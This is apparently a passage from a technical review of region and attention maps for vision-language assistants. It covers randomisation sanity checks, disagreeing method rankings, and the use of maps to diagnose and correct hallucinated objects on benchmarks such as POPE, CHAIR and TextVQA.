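
1. Make a map for one word of a fixed answer with the intact model.
2. Randomise the decoder from its last layer to its first, and remake the map for the same word at each stage. Teacher forcing is essential here, because a random decoder writes gibberish.
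3. Restore the decoder and randomise only the projector.
4. Restore the projector and randomise only the encoder, block by block.

If the map still outlines the dog when the decoder's weights are randomized, the outline comes from the encoder or the picture and can't show how the decoder used the image. With a random projector, the decoder receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, but each vector still comes from its own patch, so a method that only detects differences between patches could still trace the dog. If a map survives a random encoder, it is probably responding to edges or to fixed positions. Rollout would probably do badly on the decoder test, because the causal mask favours early tokens whatever the weights are.

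The tester should compare the maps both before and after rescaling. For example, occlusion applied to a decoder with random weights should give scores close to zero everywhere, but rescaling would turn the remaining noise into a colourful map. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because the map of a badly chosen attention head would also change with the weights and could still be wrong about which regions the answer depended on.

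### Why the rankings disagree

T-MM's rank can vary a lot between studies. On LLaVA-1.5, Xing and colleagues found that it trailed Grad-CAM on both deletion and insertion for all four benchmarks. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, it beat the other methods that need the model's weights. These findings don't strictly conflict, because *AnswerMap*'s comparison left out Grad-CAM, and Xing and colleagues' comparison left out TAM and raw attention. But T-MM's rank also varies within Xing and colleagues' results. On LLaVA-OneVision, it beat Grad-CAM on insertion for every benchmark but still trailed it on deletion.

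The choice of layers is one probable cause. Shen got much better maps from T-MM by using only the last 12 layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B. The opposite seems to hold in *AnswerMap*, where T-MM's agreement was 0.66 with all the layers of Qwen3-VL 4B and 0.42 with only the last block. Keeping a single block is a more drastic cut than keeping 12 layers, and the smaller model has fewer early layers in which noise can build up. Reports of T-MM results therefore need to include which layers were used.

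The amount of the picture that the tester removes or restores matters as well. These are the insertion scores that Gong and colleagues measured for captions of COCO photographs:

| Share of pixels restored | TAM | AttnLRP | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 15% | 23.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 45.2 | 45.7 | 38.4 |

At 15%, TAM is far ahead and rollout looks useless, but at 30%, TAM and AttnLRP are tied and rollout is close behind. On deletion at 15%, TAM is no better than raw attention, and both are well behind rollout. A paper that reports only one level could rank these three methods in almost any order.

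Rollout's results also depend on the kind of answer. It did nearly as well as AttnLRP when Gong and colleagues deleted 30% of the pixels, but in *AnswerMap* its cells changed 9.5% of the TextVQA answers, hardly more than random cells. A caption mentions things all over the picture, so deleting scattered pixels will remove some of the evidence wherever they fall. The answer to a TextVQA question usually depends on one small piece of text, which a scattered map can easily miss.

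Benchmark averages may hide further disagreement. According to *AnswerMap*, Xurui Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* that the faithfulness of attention varies from one input to another. Often none of the attended regions was necessary by itself. In those cases, removing the regions one at a time would give a correct map the same low score as a wrong one.

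## Using region maps to diagnose hallucinated objects

People often want a region map when an answer is wrong. A common mistake is object hallucination, in which the assistant names an object that isn't in the image or confirms that it is there. These hallucinations have several causes, and a faithful map looks different for each.

### Counting hallucinated objects

POPE, a benchmark from 2023, consists of yes/no questions about COCO photographs, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are not in the photograph. These absent objects are picked at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. The last set, called adversarial, is meant to be the hardest. For a photograph of a dining table with no fork, it might include a question about a fork.

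COCO's annotators overlooked some objects, so POPE can count a correct "yes" as a hallucination. RePOPE, from 2025, has corrected labels.

CHAIR, from 2018, grades captions by comparing the objects they mention with COCO's labels. It gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

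If there is no chair in the picture, the caption "a dog on a sofa beside a chair" has a CHAIR$_i$ of one third. But "a dog on a sofa beside a lamp" gets a perfect score of zero even if there is no lamp, because CHAIR counts only objects in COCO's 80 categories, which don't include lamps. A method can also lower both scores just by making the assistant write shorter captions.

### Why an assistant names an absent object

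Suppose again that an assistant writes "lamp" for a photograph without one. It may have predicted the word from the preceding text, "sofa beside a", without using the image. It may have mistaken a tall vase for a lamp. Or it may have relied on the side table, which was the right place to look, and still given the wrong answer.

| What went wrong | Faithful map for "lamp" | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
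| Nothing in the picture supports the word | nearly blank before rescaling | blur the whole picture and see whether "lamp" stays about as likely |
| The assistant misread a lookalike | bright on the vase | show the vase alone and ask what it is |
| The assistant used the right place but answered wrongly | bright on the side table | test whether "table" is readable from the image tokens there |

These causes can produce the same map. The map would mark the side table whether the table made "lamp" more likely by association or the assistant mistook the table itself for a lamp. Showing the assistant only the table helps distinguish the two, since an assistant that misread the table's shape would probably still call it a lamp.

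### When nothing in the picture looks like the object

*AnswerMap* scores each part of a picture by asking whether strips of it, shown alone, contain the object. If no strip does, values should be low across the whole map. On POPE, 223 of the assistant's 4,006 "yes" answers were hallucinations. The map's highest value separated these from the correct "yes" answers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.833, meaning that a randomly chosen correct "yes" has a higher maximum than a randomly chosen hallucinated one about 83% of the time.

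This signal is useful but would work poorly as an alarm, because hallucinations are rare here. An area of 0.833 roughly corresponds to a threshold that catches three quarters of the hallucinations and wrongly flags a quarter of the correct answers. That threshold would flag about 167 hallucinations and 946 correct answers, so only 15% of the flagged answers would be hallucinations.

The check is also close to repeating the POPE question on smaller pictures, so a natural baseline is the probability of the original "yes", which requires no extra computation. On adversarial POPE questions, Mann and colleagues found that output confidence barely predicted correctness in three other assistants, with areas under the curve of 0.53 to 0.55. The peak therefore probably adds information beyond this baseline, although their test included "no" answers.

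The logit lens allows a similar check without asking the model further questions. If no image token's hidden state resembles the word "lamp", the word probably didn't come from a visible lamp. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work that used the logit lens on image tokens to study a model's confidence in real and hallucinated objects, and then corrected the tokens to reduce hallucination.

The deletion test in *AnswerMap* suggests that hallucinated claims are tied to particular regions of the image, although the paper describes them as tied to none. The table shows how often a "yes" answer changed when the researchers greyed out an eighth of the image.

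| Original answer | Map's region removed (%) | Random region removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 41.0 | 1.4 |
| Hallucinated "yes" | 69.5 | 11.2 |

Removing the map's region changed the hallucinated answers six times as often as removing a random region. Many of these answers therefore depended on something in the picture, though it usually didn't look much like the object when shown alone. Something that slightly resembles the object, or is associated with it, would fit this pattern better than a pure language prior.

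### Lookalikes and fragile answers

EAGLE searches for the regions that support a chosen word, so it should be well suited to finding parts of an image that resemble the hallucinated object. Chen and colleagues give several examples besides the surfboard that LLaVA-1.5 mistook for a snowboard. Qwen2.5-VL reported a phone where a reflective patch resembled a screen, and a bicycle where the background contained circular patterns. InternVL3.5 confused a fork with a spoon.

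They also measured whether removing the misleading regions corrects the answer. For each assistant, they collected RePOPE questions it had answered wrongly, including some where it had missed an object. Their maps are for the correct word, so they presumably removed the lowest-ranked regions, which do little to support the correct answer or even count against it. The table gives the percentage of errors they corrected by removing at most 10% of the regions.

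| Assistant | EAGLE | iGOS++ | LLaVA-CAM | TAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 77.5 | 37.5 | 19.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 80.4 | 37.6 | 42.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.9 | 32.4 | 35.4 | 22.5 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 80.0 | 38.8 | 36.4 | 28.6 |

To correct an error, EAGLE had to remove 7% to 14% of the regions on average, depending on the assistant. The other methods had to remove 41% to 66%. These large differences don't establish that the removed regions caused the errors, because some wrong answers change under almost any disturbance.

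The random deletions in *AnswerMap* give a first idea of this fragility. Covering a single arbitrary part of the image changed 11.2% of the hallucinated answers but only 1.4% of the correct ones, apparently because the assistant's confidence was much lower when it hallucinated.

The other methods in the table above provide a second estimate. Their insertion and deletion scores on these errors were nearly equal. For TAM on LLaVA-1.5, for example, both were 0.417. In eight of the twelve cases, the insertion score was lower than the deletion score. If both tests used the same fill, these maps ranked the regions hardly better than an arbitrary order would. Yet removing the regions they highlighted corrected 19% to 42% of the errors.

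EAGLE also has many more chances to find a correction than a single random deletion. If each random deletion had an independent 11.2% chance of correcting an error, at least one of 20 would succeed 91% of the time, since 1 − 0.888²⁰ = 0.91. The true figure would be lower, because real errors vary in how easily random deletions correct them, and some would persist after any number of deletions. But EAGLE makes thousands of passes for each map, so a fair control would be the best result from equally many random deletions, each removing at most 10% of the regions.

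Masking can also introduce new evidence. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL answered that there was no truck in a street scene with sheep. After they masked the misleading regions, it answered that there was one, partly hidden behind "a large black shape that appears to be edited into the photo". That shape is very probably the mask, so the corrected answer may rest on a guess about what the mask was hiding rather than on the removal of misleading evidence. Using an image editor to replace the regions with plausible background would be a better test.

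### The right place and the wrong answer

Some wrong answers come with maps that mark the right place. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Seeing but Not Believing* using VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers, tokens inside the boxes received much more attention than other image tokens, even when the assistant answered wrongly. The pattern appeared in several families of assistants.

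Their examples include an assistant that refused to answer although the evidence was there, and one that gave a partly correct answer. In a third, the assistant connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often appear together in training text. This assistant attended to the evidence but followed its language prior instead, so its attention map would look fine.

Attention shows only that some heads read from those tokens, although the title suggests that the assistant saw the evidence. The heads could attend to the tokens for the small print on a receipt even if the vision encoder had blurred that print beyond recovery. Veikherman and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They found that the right answer was often readable from an object's image tokens when the assistant gave a wrong one. Combining the two tests on the same errors would be useful.

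Xing and colleagues sorted the 100 answers whose maps they had judged by eye into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the marked region was sensible. When the answer is wrong, a sensible region suggests misreading or faulty reasoning, and an irrelevant one suggests that the assistant missed the evidence. Accuracy scores can't reveal right answers with irrelevant regions, where the assistant may fail on the next picture.

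For questions about the scene as a whole, all the assistants tended to answer correctly and mark sensible regions. LLaVA-OneVision marked sensible regions more often than LLaVA-1.5 on most types of question, but this didn't always make it more accurate. The sorting is fairly crude, because it divides so few samples among five types of question and four groups.

### Sharp attention and reliable answers

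Mann and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea that an answer is more trustworthy when its attention map has one neat bright spot on the right object. They used LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. For each layer, they averaged the attention over all heads and answer tokens, then measured how concentrated it was in two ways. The first was entropy, which is low when a few tokens get most of the attention. For the second, they kept the tokens that made up the top 30% of the attention, grouped those that touched, and counted the groups beyond the first.

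Neither measure was related to whether the answer was correct. The correlation was 0.001 for the number of extra patches, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.034 to 0.036, and −0.012 for entropy. However, masking the patches the models attended to most lowered accuracy, so the models did depend on them.

Averaging over all heads probably makes attention look less informative than it is, because it hides the few heads that locate objects but keeps the attention sinks. Mann and colleagues partly addressed this by using only the heads that contributed most to the answer's logit. With those heads, attention features explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness (a correlation of about 0.28). A classifier trained on the attention in all 32 of LLaVA-1.5's layers reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness, but people are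 unlikely to find it by looking for a sharp map.

Other signals predicted correctness much better. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 7B | PaliGemma 3B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Output confidence | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
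| Classifier on one layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The hidden-state classifier has an advantage because it learns from labelled right and wrong answers to the same kind of question. It doesn't always score highest on other benchmarks. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, output confidence reached 0.892 and the classifier 0.795. Some of the smaller results look unreliable. The classifier's score for PaliGemma on LLaVA-Bench is 0.834 in this paper but 0.738 in a companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026). In the companion paper, all three assistants' LLaVA-Bench scores are identical to their POPE scores, possibly because of a copying error.

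Checking whether sampled answers agree requires no labels, but it takes ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. It can also miss hallucinations caused by a strong language prior, because the assistant may report the same absent object, such as a lamp, in every sample. When all ten samples agreed, the answer was still wrong about 9% of the time.

A sharp attention map can be misleading. In one case, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. It concentrated its attention in a compact patch but wrongly answered "No". The logit lens showed "Yes" becoming more likely through the first ten layers, but "No" was far ahead by layer 14, a reversal that does not appear in the attention map.

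*Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that attention alone can't reliably distinguish hallucinated outputs from correct ones. Its method combines attention with gradients to measure how each token's influence spreads through the model.

### Using maps to correct answers

Several methods also use a map to improve the answer, including Allouche and Keshet's, which uses relevance propagation. According to Chen and colleagues, VaLSe uses gradient and attention maps to find noisy regions that contribute to hallucinations.

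Liu and colleagues developed a method called VEA, which darkens the parts of the picture that receive little attention and asks the question again. First, they use about 100 examples to find the layers whose attention best matches the evidence boxes drawn by people, and keep the top 10%. For a new question, they average the attention in these layers, remove isolated bright spots and smooth the result. If $e_p$ is the final map's value at pixel $p$, from 0 to 1, the pixel's new brightness is

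$$\hat I_p = \big(\beta + (1-\beta)\, e_p\big)\, I_p$$

With their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, a pixel with a score of 1 keeps its full brightness and a pixel with a score of 0 loses half of it.

VEA was compared with four other methods on eight assistants. The questions were about text in documents and photographs, so the results concern overlooked evidence more than hallucinated objects. The table gives the average gain in exact-match accuracy, in percentage points.

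| Method | What it does | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | tells the assistant to attend to the evidence | 0.1 |
| VAR | masks the picture using the last layer's attention | 2.2 |
| CGR | makes the assistant write down details, then answer | 3.6 |
| AGLA | masks irrelevant regions with a Grad-CAM map and combines the outputs for both pictures | 4.4 |
| VEA | darkens regions that get little attention in selected layers | 5.7 |

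VEA raised every assistant's accuracy, by 3.6 to 11.1 points, so it is a promising way to get better answers. But several details of the experiment show that such gains don't prove that a map is faithful.

Liu and colleagues used another model's attention map for half the assistants they tested. They had memory problems when extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5, so they used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to highlight the images for both. The average gain was 5.8 points for the four assistants with a borrowed map and 5.5 points for the four in the Qwen and Gemma families. A map of what Qwen2.5-VL attended to can't explain why LLaVA-NeXT gave its original answer, but it still helped LLaVA-NeXT answer better. The maps only had to mark where the answer was, and the researchers had chosen the layers for that purpose.

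Even a map that locates the evidence poorly can improve accuracy. On Gemma 3 27B, VAR's map ranked a token inside the evidence box above one outside it only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%, but it raised accuracy by 4.1 points. VEA's map ranked them correctly 81% of the time and raised accuracy by 6.0 points. CGR, which uses no map, gained 3.6 points on average.

The look of the highlighting matters too. Leaving out the smoothing step lowered VEA's accuracy by 5.1 points, and leaving out the selection of layers lowered it by 2.4. Without smoothing, the highlighting has sharp-edged blocks of light and dark, which probably interfere with how the assistant processes the image, whether or not the map identifies the right evidence.

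Random regions are a good control here as well. *AnswerMap* gave Qwen3-VL 4B the original picture with a close-up of the map's brightest region, and asked 500 TextVQA questions again. The close-up corrected 50% of the 42 wrong answers, but one of a random region corrected 38%, a difference of about five answers. The benefit was clearer for answers that had been right. The map's close-up made 4% of them wrong, compared with 6% for a random one. Overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4% with the map's region and fell to 89.0% with a random one.
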